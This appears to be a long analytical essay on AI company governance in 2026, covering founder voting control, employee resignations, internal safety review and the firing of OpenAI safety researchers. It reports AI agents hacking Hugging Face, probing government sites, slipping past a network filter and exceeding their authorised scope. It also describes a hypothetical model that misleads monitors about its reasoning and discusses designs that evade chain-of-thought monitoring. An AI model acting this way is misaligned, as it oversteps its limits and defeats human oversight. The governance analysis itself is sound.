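xAI bought X, the social network formerly called Twitter, in March 2025, and the combined company did not restore xAI's public benefit status. SpaceX bought the combined company in February 2026. In its accounts, SpaceX treats both mergers as deals between companies under common control, meaning Musk controlled both the buyer and the seller each time. Anyone at xAI who wanted the benefit purpose written into the merger terms would therefore have had to ask Musk.

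Losing public benefit corporation (PBC) status may have made little practical difference, because the status binds directors only loosely and xAI had not been reporting on its purpose anyway. It would be a stretch to blame any particular decision at xAI on the missing status, but the episode is evidence of how little a stated purpose can bind the person who controls the company. OpenAI and Anthropic are also PBCs, but the OpenAI Foundation can refuse to approve a change of mission, and the directors elected by Anthropic's trust can refuse to propose a charter amendment. Nobody at xAI had comparable power, so Musk could drop its purpose when he chose.

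### Dissent and shareholder votes at Meta

In July 2026 Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed a letter asking the US government to help develop ways to pace AI development. The same day, Zuckerberg attacked rival laboratories for talk that was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. He told *The New York Times* that controlling AI tightly would mean "abandoning our values".

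The two positions are closer than they look, because a person could consistently want both the option to slow AI development and broadly shared control over it. The signatories wanted to be able to slow down later, and did not ask anyone to pause now. Zuckerberg mainly objected to putting AI in a few hands. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, he wrote that AI is a serious matter, but that it is "inherently problematic" to see an extreme concentration of power as the only safe path.

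Zuckerberg, not Zhao, could decide what Meta did next. On 10 August Meta launched new open-weight models, which outsiders can download and run themselves, and Zuckerberg criticised American restrictions that he said helped foreign laboratories (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). Zhao may have influenced how Meta tested the models, since a chief scientist should have a good deal of what Aghion and Tirole call real authority over technical questions. Publishing the weights is very hard to undo, and Zhao could advise Zuckerberg on whether to do it but not outvote him, so Zuckerberg's warning about concentrated power applies fairly well to his own company.

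Outside shareholders are in no better position. Zuckerberg held 66% of the votes at Meta's 2026 meeting, enough to decide every proposal even if all other shareholders voted against him. The table gives the official results from corpgov and a rough estimate of support among the other shareholders. The estimate divides each result by the 34% of votes Zuckerberg did not hold and assumes that he opposed every proposal.

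| Proposal at Meta, May 2026 | Official support | Support without Zuckerberg |
|---|---|---|
| Change the dual-class share structure | 26.5% | About 78% |
| Disclose results by share class | 20.1% | About 59% |
| Oversight of data use in AI | 10.2% | About 30% |
| Data protection and AI chatbots | 6.6% | About 19% |
| Link executive pay to child safety | 3.4% | About 10% |

Zuckerberg's votes defeated the first two proposals, but on these figures the other three would have failed even without his votes. Equal voting at Meta would have given outside investors more power, but at least in 2026 it would not have led them to vote for more oversight of AI. Large fund managers often side with management on such questions, and some investors may have disliked the proposals' wording more than their aim.

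Support can come closer to a majority. In *Meta SEC Filing* (2026), campaigners calculated that a 2025 human rights proposal won more than 46% of the votes, excluding Zuckerberg's. They have an interest in a high figure, but they used the same method as the table.

The outcome was similar at Alphabet's June meeting, where all ten shareholder proposals failed. A proposal for one vote per share got 31% support, or an estimated 96% with insiders excluded. It only requested a plan to phase in equal votes over about seven years, so even a majority would not have forced the directors to act. Such votes mostly produce a public count of how many investors disagree with the founders, which journalists and regulators can use.

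### The case for a founder who cannot be removed

A founder with a majority of the votes can delay a profitable model without fear of being fired. A hired chief executive at a company with dispersed owners would have to explain the lost revenue from such a delay every quarter, and might be fired before its benefits became visible, particularly if it prevented a disaster.

A founder who controls the votes but owns only a small part of the company also bears only a small part of the financial loss from caution. If Meta held back a model and lost $10 billion in value, Zuckerberg's share of the loss would be about $1.3 billion, and other shareholders would bear the rest. Critics of these structures object to that division of risk. Fortune (2026) reported that public investment officials opposed SpaceX's plans because ordinary shareholders would carry most of the economic risk while Musk silenced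 their voice. Limiting the founder's losses may be useful for safety when he chooses to be careful, but it also protects him when he is reckless.

Investors at least know what they are buying. Shang Chou, co-founder of an investment firm, told Sen, Kerber and McGee that with founders such as Musk and Altman, people think less about valuation than about being offered "a seat on a rocket ship". Investors who think this way are unlikely to revolt over one delayed product.

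Google's history in China is probably the best example in favour of founder control. In 2010 the company stopped censoring its Chinese search results and largely gave up the market, a decision that Brin pushed for. Ordinary shareholders might have objected but could not have overruled him and Page. Yet by 2018, when Page and Brin still had majority control, Google was secretly working on a new censored search engine for China. It abandoned the project after employees protested and politicians criticised it.

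The safety mission therefore depends on whether the founder stays committed to it, which nobody can check in advance. Few founders have a longer record of public concern about AI than Musk, who warned of its dangers for years before he founded xAI and signed a March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Yet xAI kept its public benefit status for little more than a year. Founders' control can also outlast their involvement. Page and Brin gave up their executive jobs at Alphabet in 2019 but still hold a majority of the votes, whereas Anthropic's founders will lose their special votes if enough of them leave the company.

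## The threat to leave, and what resignations achieve

Even Zuckerberg, who can ignore Meta's other shareholders, needs researchers who know how to train a model. Few people have worked on the largest training runs, much of what they know is not written down, and rivals would hire them at once. The blog Astral Codex Ten estimates that good AI researchers are worth tens of millions of dollars each, and argues that if a dozen of the best threatened to walk out, their company would want to negotiate whether or not labour law required it.

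The threat to leave gives power mainly to the people who train the models rather than to safety researchers, and that power also depends on the size of the demand.

### When management gives way

Marram, the invented developer, employs 40 researchers who can train its largest models. Some of them threaten to resign unless it delays a launch until the hacking tests are finished. The numbers here are purely illustrative. The delay would cost Marram $500 million in sales, and each departure would cost it $50 million. Management thinks each researcher who signs the threat has a 60% chance of actually leaving if refused. It gives way if

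signatories × 60% × $50 million > $500 million.

With 16 signatories the expected loss is $480 million, and management refuses. With 17 it is $510 million, and management delays the launch.

| Situation at Marram | Cost of one departure | Chance that a signatory leaves | Signatures needed, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $50 million | 60% | 17 |
| Large unvested share awards | $50 million | 20% | 40 are not enough |
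| Just before a stock-market listing | $100 million | 30% | 17 |
| AI does much of the research | $20 million | 60% | 40 are not enough |

Shares vest when an employee has worked long enough to keep them. A researcher with a large award due to vest next year would lose it by leaving before then, and management knows this. If management puts each signatory's chance of leaving at 20%, even 40 signatures add up to an expected loss of only $400 million.

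A coming listing makes each departure do Marram more harm, because it would alarm investors just before the offering, but it also gives employees a strong reason to stay until they can sell their shares. These effects cancel out exactly in the table, but only by coincidence of the numbers chosen. After the listing, employees who have sold their shares can afford to leave, but their departures can no longer disrupt the offering.

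AI that does research weakens the threat if it makes each researcher less costly to lose, even if it cannot completely replace anyone. If each departure costs $20 million, all 40 signatures are worth $480 million, and management refuses. Astral Codex Ten says AI could start making researchers obsolete within about a year, and urges them to use their leverage soon.

The formula leaves out some factors. Losing a whole team probably harms the developer more than the sum of the individual losses, which strengthens the researchers' position. But managers may fear that giving in once will invite further demands, and a founder who cannot be dismissed may accept a loss that a hired chief executive would not.

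The researchers also have to reach 17 signatures, and nobody wants to be one of only three signatories. Suppose five would sign whatever the others did, five more would sign once there were five signatures, and another seven would sign once there were ten. The letter would reach 17. But if one of the first five had resigned in protest a month earlier, it would stop at four, because the next group would sign only after a fifth signature. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described chains like this in 1978. Organisers can reduce the risk by collecting signatures privately and publishing them only when they have enough. OpenAI's staff needed this less in November 2023, when their executives were signing too and Microsoft had offered everyone a job.

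### The group that left to found Anthropic

A researcher who has resigned can no longer withhold her labour, so she has to influence the company in some other way. The group that left OpenAI around the end of 2020 did so by competing with it. Dario Amodei, who had been OpenAI's vice-president of research, founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and several other former colleagues.

OpenAI lost some of the main people behind its language model GPT-3, but it kept its partnership with Microsoft and launched ChatGPT two years later. The departures had little immediate effect on public debate because the group did not attack OpenAI when leaving.

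The departure of Anthropic's founders from OpenAI had much larger effects later than it did at first. Anthropic published its safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its own that December. This is some evidence that people who leave can set an example for their old employer. But the founders also gave OpenAI a formidable rival, which made it harder for either company to slow down. Jacob Coxon, who worked at both, wrote in 2026 that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first". Even if the founders left for sincere reasons, it is hard to say whether AI became safer as a result, since nobody knows how OpenAI would have behaved if they had stayed and Anthropic had not been a competitor.

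### The Superalignment team and its computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems more capable than people. It publicly promised the team 20% of its computing power. Lawfare points out that this was a serious commitment for a company whose main expense is computing. The promise covered only what OpenAI had secured by then, spread over four years.

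The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Sutskever's public farewell was friendly, but Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been "struggling for compute". Fortune (2024) reported that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for quite some time.

OpenAI dissolved the team almost immediately. Other safety researchers kept leaving over the summer, including the co-founder John Schulman. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had left in April, estimated in an interview with Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's AGI safety staff had fallen from about 30 people to about 16. Leike and Schulman both joined Anthropic, a rival developer.

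The departures probably hastened one change at OpenAI, though the company did not give them as the reason. Eleven days after Leike's post, its board announced the Safety and Security Committee, which can now halt a release. Altman was a member at first, and the committee became more independent only that September.

Leike's criticism had a more obvious effect on public debate. Journalists and critics were still quoting his remark about shiny products two years later. But the criticism did not get the team the 20% of computing power it had been promised. Outsiders could not measure how much the team was receiving. Its members could enforce the promise only by complaining or leaving, and once they had left, there was no team to receive the computing power.

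### Silence in return for vested equity

Many people who left OpenAI before May 2024 said very little about why, partly because of their exit papers. OpenAI paid staff partly in units that gave them a share of future profits. When they left, it asked them to sign a release that included a lifelong promise not to criticise the company and forbade them to mention that the promise existed. Anyone who did not sign within 60 days could lose units that had already vested. The company's documents also let it exclude former employees from sales of the units, so even someone who kept their units might be unable to turn them into cash.

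Kokotajlo refused to sign, according to NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?* He expected to lose equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. On 17 May, the same day as Leike's post, the journalist Kelsey Piper described the terms in Vox. Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he had not known about the provision and that it should never have been in the documents. Piper then published company documents, one of them signed by Altman, that allowed OpenAI to take back vested equity.

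By 23 May OpenAI had told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed its exit papers. It also released them from their promise not to criticise the company, unless the promise was mutual, and dropped that clause from its standard exit papers.

This is the clearest concession in any of these cases, and OpenAI made it within a week. The bargaining model explains it fairly well. OpenAI had apparently never enforced the threat, so it lost little by giving it up. Keeping it would have left every current employee wondering whether their savings depended on their silence. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, argues that AI companies respond to criticism partly because they fear their staff will decide they are "the bad guys", making it harder to keep and hire people. The episode supports his argument, at least when a demand is easy to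 meet and refusing it is embarrassing.

Former employees could then speak without risking their equity. Eleven months later, twelve of them filed the court brief in support of nonprofit control.

### Jacob Coxon and David Robinson

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of building a model. He wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" and said he was leaving the industry, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). The post had more than 125 million views within days, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

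Giving up equity made Coxon's warning more credible. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had been at Anthropic for four months and would have received his first shares after six. He still had a financial interest in AI through his equity in OpenAI, but he was criticising that company too. He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He was worried about what the pressure to race would lead to. His resignation is therefore good evidence of how worried he was, but not of any misconduct at Anthropic.

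In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) asked why Coxon's post had spread so much further than earlier ones like it. Support from people who stayed is probably part of the reason. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, added that the most senior employees were the most concerned, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Coxon was harder to dismiss as one unhappy employee when people in charge of the work agreed. The timing also helped, because models from both companies had recently broken into other organisations' systems.

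The effect on public debate was large. Huamani (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) described a surge of public attention to AI risk, which grew when the chief executives of AI companies called for a slowdown.

An effect on Anthropic is much harder to find. Coxon accepted that his exit would not slow the race, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. Before he left, Anthropic and OpenAI had both paused some training because of the break-ins. Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down only days after the post, so Coxon may have influenced his decision or at least its timing. But in July more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had asked for ways to slow development, and Amodei had plenty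 of other reasons. Anthropic went ahead with its listing ten weeks later.

Others left after Coxon. Punto Informatico's *Ha scritto i report sulla sicurezza di OpenAI, poi se n'è andato* names Joe Benton of Anthropic and three people from Google DeepMind. Some of them may have been planning to leave anyway.

David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI became public on 3 October. He had worked there for three and a half years, helped to draft its safety framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he argued that AI companies should work like nuclear power plants, with layers of backup so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. He criticised OpenAI more specifically than Coxon did, saying that it launched products and then fixed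 the problems that appeared.

OpenAI replied that it was tightening the security of its testing systems and working more with outside testers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). It announced no change in response to the essay. It had just shelved a model, but Constantin attributes that to the model failing OpenAI's own safety tests, and the news came out before the essay. The company also lost the person who led the writing of its safety reports, which outsiders rely on.

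Robinson's essay added expertise and a concrete proposal to the debate, but it was not much of a surprise. He conceded that resigning from OpenAI had become "something of a cliché", according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. Each new resignation may attract less attention than the last unless the person leaving has something new to say.

### Quitting or staying

Hubinger and Coxon agreed about the danger but made opposite choices. People who want safer AI have argued for years about which choice is right.

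One argument for quitting is that a pretraining researcher who thinks the race is reckless speeds it up by staying. A company that pays tens of millions of dollars for a researcher evidently does not think it can replace her easily, which weakens the usual reply that somebody else would do her job. Her protest is also more convincing if she gives something up. An employee who warns of extinction and then collects her shares leaves people wondering whether she means it or is advertising how powerful the product is. Staying also lets the company use her reputation to reassure recruits and regulators.

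The argument for staying builds on Hirschman's point that the best critics tend to leave first. After they leave, the average employee cares less about safety, even though nobody has changed their mind, and the next dissenter has fewer allies, as at Marram. One exit can also lead to another. Futurism's *I’ve been unsettled by some of the shifts over the last year* reported that Rosie Campbell decided to leave OpenAI after her close colleague Miles Brundage resigned.

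Even a few people can do useful work in a company that mostly ignores them. The essay *Ten people on the inside* argues that ten thoughtful employees with a minimal budget could substantially reduce the risk from a careless developer, especially if outside researchers prepared work for them to use. Worried employees may also influence the colleagues they have lunch with, and can leave a written record of their objections, according to a comment in the discussion *Do you think it would be better if no one who worked*. The median guess in Buck and Anders's *How useful is the information you get from working inside* is that inside access is worth as much as seeing two and a half months into the future, which is a considerable advantage in AI, though a modest one in most industries.

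Some employees might refuse to do work they consider harmful and wait to be dismissed. A commenter in *They fired him because he refused to help AI capabilities* predicted that the company would usually sideline such a person, because dismissing her would make her a martyr, and expected a loud resignation like Coxon's to have more effect.

Much of the dispute seems to come from treating all employees alike. The case for leaving is strong for someone whose work mainly makes models more capable, because the company loses labour it needs. A safety researcher who leaves withdraws labour that critics want more of, so she has good reason to stay as long as the company gives her the resources to do the work. Leike, a safety researcher, could no longer get those resources, and staying would probably have achieved little. In either job, it makes sense to threaten to leave before resigning and to ask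 for something specific, which lawyers who advise AI employees also suggest, according to Astral Codex Ten. None of the people who left in 2020, 2024 or 2026 is publicly known to have named a concession that would have kept them, so these cases are weak evidence about what a credible threat could win.

Better evidence would come from comparing safety teams that had lost their most outspoken members with similar teams that had not. If those who remain do care less, the depleted teams should raise fewer objections, get less computing power and delay fewer releases. Anonymous staff surveys before and after a wave of departures could show whether individuals had changed their opinions or the overall results had shifted only because people left. The Superalignment case cannot settle the question, because computing power was short both before and after the resignations.

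In 2025 the venture capital firm SignalFire estimated two-year retention at 80% for Anthropic, 78% for Google DeepMind, 67% for OpenAI and 64% for Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to make the opposite move. These figures suggest that a reputation for safety may help a company keep people, but Anthropic's fast growth and the rising value of its shares may also have contributed. The figures do not separate safety researchers from other staff, include reasons for leaving or cover the departures of 2026. Kokotajlo's estimate for OpenAI covers safety staff specifically and shows a large fall, of nearly half. However, it is one former employee's count, and it does not show what the 16 who stayed were able to change.

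## Raising safety concerns inside the company

Employees who stay can object through their company's procedures. At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, researchers supply evidence about a model and executives decide what to do about it. Directors can intervene only in matters they hear about. Three events in 2026 tested these arrangements: OpenAI paused training after its agents broke into another company's systems, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, and Anthropic privately drafted a federal law.

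### From a test result to a decision

Suppose a researcher at OpenAI finds that a new model gives misleading explanations of its reasoning when it detects monitoring. She tells her manager, and the safety team repeats the test. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, serious results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a staff panel appointed by OpenAI's leaders. The group assesses whether the model has crossed a risk threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough, then recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he designates, can accept or reject the recommendation. The group cannot block a release by withholding its advice, since OpenAI stated in the 2023 version that it had no power to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can still halt a release.

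Her finding might not get that far, because the 2025 framework has firm thresholds for only three kinds of danger: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. It lists models that undermine their own monitoring as a topic for further research, with no threshold that requires anyone to act.

Before Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of applying the policy, decided whether to go ahead. They first asked staff for comments and told the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Since the rewrite, Anthropic has set out its evidence in risk reports. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, questioned the methods behind a risk report but agreed that the risk was low.

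Under the 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, internal councils review and approve the plan for any model that comes close to a dangerous level of capability. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the company, leads one of these councils.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises | Safety Advisory Group | Safety teams, other staff, outside reviewers | Safety teams |
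| Decides | Chief executive or his delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Councils of staff and executives |
| Can overrule | Safety and Security Committee, or the board | Board | Google's and Alphabet's leaders |

Each company also has channels for reporting misconduct. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy offers staff an anonymous hotline and forbids retaliation against those who report in good faith. Anthropic promised that staff could report breaches of its scaling policy anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and that complaints about the officer would go to the board. Google's code of conduct also bans retaliation. These channels are suited to reporting broken rules, such as a skipped test. A researcher who thinks a properly approved design is too dangerous has no breach to report, so she has to persuade others that she is right.

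Safety concerns also have to be passed up through several people to reach the board committee. If there are four handovers between the researcher and the committee, and people pass on 80% of serious concerns at each one, about 41% (0.8⁴) reach the committee. Some filtering is unavoidable, because part-time directors cannot read every test result. But the people who filter usually work for the executives whose launch the concern would delay. Letting safety staff write to the committee directly would bring it more of the serious concerns, but also more false alarms.

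### Who paused OpenAI's training

In August and September 2026, OpenAI decided four times to stop or delay work. The table draws on OpenAI's account, *Path to Astra*, and on reports by Reuters and the Press Trust of India. OpenAI released the Astra model in September as GPT-6 Astra.

| Announced or reported | What OpenAI did | What preceded it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Paused internal Astra work that did not meet stricter controls | It could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level in hacking |
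| 18 August | Paused some reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August | Its agents had hacked Hugging Face in July |
| By 25 September | Paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | An agent in training had slipped past a network filter on 20 September |
| 28 September | Shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope |

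The Associated Press instead linked the late September pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. Either way, OpenAI acted after a model had done something it should not have.

OpenAI announced these as company decisions and did not say who made them. Under its framework, it was most likely Altman or someone he designated. The Safety and Security Committee may have pressed for them, but there is no public evidence that it ordered any. The two formal delays that its chair, Zico Kolter, described in court came before these events.

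Staff most clearly influenced the decision to shelve the release, because OpenAI's own testing produced the evidence against the model. Their influence on the training pauses looks weaker. OpenAI is not known to have paused anything in May, when some staff first noticed the agents' odd messages. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni) counts 394 OpenAI employees who signed the summer's petition on pacing AI development. Managers must have learned something about the company's mood from the petition, but it did not ask for a halt. The incidents probably did the most to bring about the pauses. They may also have helped the testers, since executives who had spent the summer explaining a break-in had good reason to take a bad test result seriously.

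OpenAI restricted Astra because of a finding at the highest risk level in the framework. It released the model in September but at first limited the strongest hacking capabilities to trusted testers, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes. By then it was also rewriting the framework. Most of it dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Updating the framework was sensible, but staff were relying on its rules while OpenAI was changing them.

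That August, Anthropic reached a different conclusion, writing in a 186-page risk report that its most capable models did not require a pause as long as it followed the safeguards described there. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company also disclosed a stronger model, "Model 2", which it had no plans to release but which staff used heavily for coding and generating data. On 31 August, however, Anthropic announced that it was pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks. A model like Model 2 is hard for any internal review to handle because there is no launch date to force a decision. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were also running inside OpenAI rather than in a public product.

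### Three researchers and a leak inquiry

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on safety at OpenAI. In 2025, before Korbak and Balesni joined, all three helped write a paper on "chain-of-thought monitorability". Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and people can read this chain of thought for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. A new architecture could let a model do more of its reasoning internally, where nobody can read it.

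*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* reconstruction carried by Hindustan Times, is the fullest account of what followed. By August 2026, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a proposal for companies to agree not to build such designs. Balesni discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He says OpenAI also authorised him to discuss it with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, and that he then shared a version without company secrets with Greenblatt.

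Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR had hired Greenblatt to help, and Korbak talked to him on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property, but Korbak complained internally that METR would not get enough access.

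On 1 September The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused". Within weeks OpenAI opened a leak inquiry. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and, according to Balesni, named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. The staff found that some of the researchers had set their Signal messages to him to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI dismissed all three in separate meetings.

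The researchers say they were told different things. The table is based on their letter, the reconstruction and the posts in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026).

| | Reason given, by the researcher's account | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | He talked too much to outside safety organisations | He removed sensitive details and kept his managers informed |
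| Wang | She repeatedly opened an executive's email | She had asked for her access to end, opened one sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |

The three safety researchers OpenAI fired say the company never explained in writing what sensitive information they had mishandled. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

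OpenAI's research leaders replied publicly on 9 October that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described. They denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns, and declined to give details because they generally keep employment matters private. A spokeswoman later said that Signal was not an approved channel, but that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said that OpenAI did not object to Wang's access to the executive's email in itself.

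Both sides agree that Korbak's job involved talking to METR, that some conversations with Greenblatt took place on Signal, and that Wang had access to an executive's inbox. They disagree about whether anyone disclosed something they should not have. The researchers and Greenblatt deny leaking confidential information, and OpenAI does not accuse them in its published note of being The Information's source. As far as is publicly known, no court or independent investigator has settled the matter.

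Wiblin thinks the stated reasons were probably pretexts, because they were weak and differed from person to person. The suspicion is fair, but different people can break different rules, and OpenAI may have evidence it has not shown. Disappearing messages also prevent an investigator from checking what someone sent. But Korbak calls using them basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley, and Ilya Sutskever sent his 2023 memo about Altman by disappearing email. Based on the public evidence, the researchers probably broke OpenAI's rules on communication channels, but it is impossible to tell whether they did anything worse.

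In April 2024, OpenAI reportedly dismissed two members of its Superalignment team, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information (Transformer, *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*). In an interview that June, Aschenbrenner said the supposed leak was a safety document he had shared with outside researchers for comment. He also said OpenAI had earlier warned him for sending directors a memo about poor security. OpenAI denied that the concerns he raised had led to his dismissal.

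### The letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies

The three researchers wrote to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, and published the letter on 8 October. They made three requests:

- OpenAI should keep its September promise to give outside evaluators ongoing access close to an employee's, and should not use the dismissals as an excuse to withdraw from it.
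- It should not go ahead with developments that make its most advanced models harder to monitor while it still relies on monitoring for safety.
- It should publicly reaffirm that staff may raise concerns inside and outside the company, and set out clearly how they may work with outside safety organisations.

They also asked OpenAI to circulate the letter among staff. They worried most that people could no longer tell what was allowed. The Hugging Face investigation had no precedent, so OpenAI was writing its policies during it, and they feared that conduct that was normal a month earlier was now grounds for dismissal. They had also heard rumours that someone had shared a board-level memo, but OpenAI had never put that allegation to them.

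Research leaders, rather than any of the three bodies, replied on 9 October. They agreed that preserving monitorability needed an industry-wide commitment that included OpenAI. They also wrote that they were finalising contracts with outside assessors, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. These statements partly answered the first two requests, but OpenAI did not promise to stop work that reduces monitorability. It later disclosed a pilot in which METR and Redwood staff had assessed its safety systems from inside the company. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share.

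On the third request, the research leaders wrote that many OpenAI researchers already worked productively with safety organisations and that the company forgave good-faith mistakes. This does little to help an employee who wants to know whether she may message an evaluator on Signal. Korbak said that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders and to raise concerns. He has an interest in saying so, but the fear is plausible even if OpenAI's decision was justified, because staff cannot learn what to avoid if nobody describes the violation.

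None of the three bodies has a published role in reviewing dismissals. The Safety and Security Committee could have asked an outside lawyer to examine the evidence and tell staff, without revealing secrets, which kinds of conduct had broken which rules. No one has said publicly that it did.

### What secrecy protects

AI developers have good reasons to guard their designs. An architecture can be worth billions of dollars to a competitor, who can copy the idea without stealing any files. Safety is another reason, because news of a design that makes models more powerful but harder to monitor might lead rivals to build their own. Pachocki worried publicly about such a race, and the dismissed researchers wrote that the article in The Information had undermined their attempt to get companies to agree on limits. Descriptions of security weaknesses can also help attackers.

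Outside experts are useful because they do not depend on the developer for promotion or shares and can compare several companies. METR's report on Hugging Face revealed the scale of the attack, which might not have become public if OpenAI had investigated alone. For companies to agree not to build unreadable designs, somebody also has to discuss those designs across companies.

The conflict is sharpest over architecture, which may determine whether people can monitor a model and is also one of the secrets companies most want to keep. When Anthropic accepted METR staff as embedded evaluators in October, it told its staff to share information with them, except for categories it considered likely to leak, including model architectures. Embedded evaluators can inspect a great deal, but they may not learn that a future model will be unreadable until the developer has built it.

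Some of this conflict is avoidable. Balesni says he removed company secrets before sharing his proposal, and OpenAI has released its monitorability tests. Outsiders can run such tests on a finished model without seeing its design, but the results come too late to influence the choice of architecture. For earlier decisions, a developer could clear one or two named outsiders to see the design and report only whether it makes monitoring harder. A written list of approved people, topics and messaging apps would take almost no effort. It would protect secrets better than leaving employees to guess, and would make later accusations easier to judge.

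### Anthropic's draft bill

Safety frameworks apply to models, so an employee who disagrees with her company's lobbying has no equivalent procedure for raising her concerns. Anthropic showed a draft federal safety law to a few congressional offices in autumn 2026. Politico published the text on 16 October, and Anthropic confirmed it was genuine, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

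Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could seek to stop a model, and it would have to ask a federal court in Washington. It would need to show a foreseeable and imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. According to Wiblin, the department would also have to prove that no milder measure would work, and any order would lapse after 45 days unless the department proved its case again.

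The judge would decide without deferring to the department or the independent evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, objected that the judge was not also required to consider the harm of *not* stopping the model, as Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. Developers could choose and pay their evaluators, who would not need a licence.

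The draft would also have overridden state laws on safety disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Another clause listed the states' power to halt a dangerous model. According to Wiblin, the leaked text did not connect that clause to the part that overrides state law, so states would have kept the power. He thought the drafters had probably meant to remove that power too.

Critics compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that had been before the House of Representatives since July. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought Anthropic's version was weaker on emergency shutdowns and on the government's power to write new rules. But he called it "pretty reasonable" and more than other developers had offered, and preferred its terms on evaluators' access to information, as quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is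 Unacceptable and Troubling*. A court could halt a developer's internal use of a model as well as its release, which would close a gap in earlier rules.

Anthropic had understandable reasons to limit the government's discretion. The Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. If the power to shut models down were easy to use, an official who disliked the company could misuse it. That risk is a better reason for court review than for such a high threshold for action, and it is hardly a reason to remove the states' power as well. Wiblin suggested letting state attorneys general go to the same court, so that a single federal official could not block every case.

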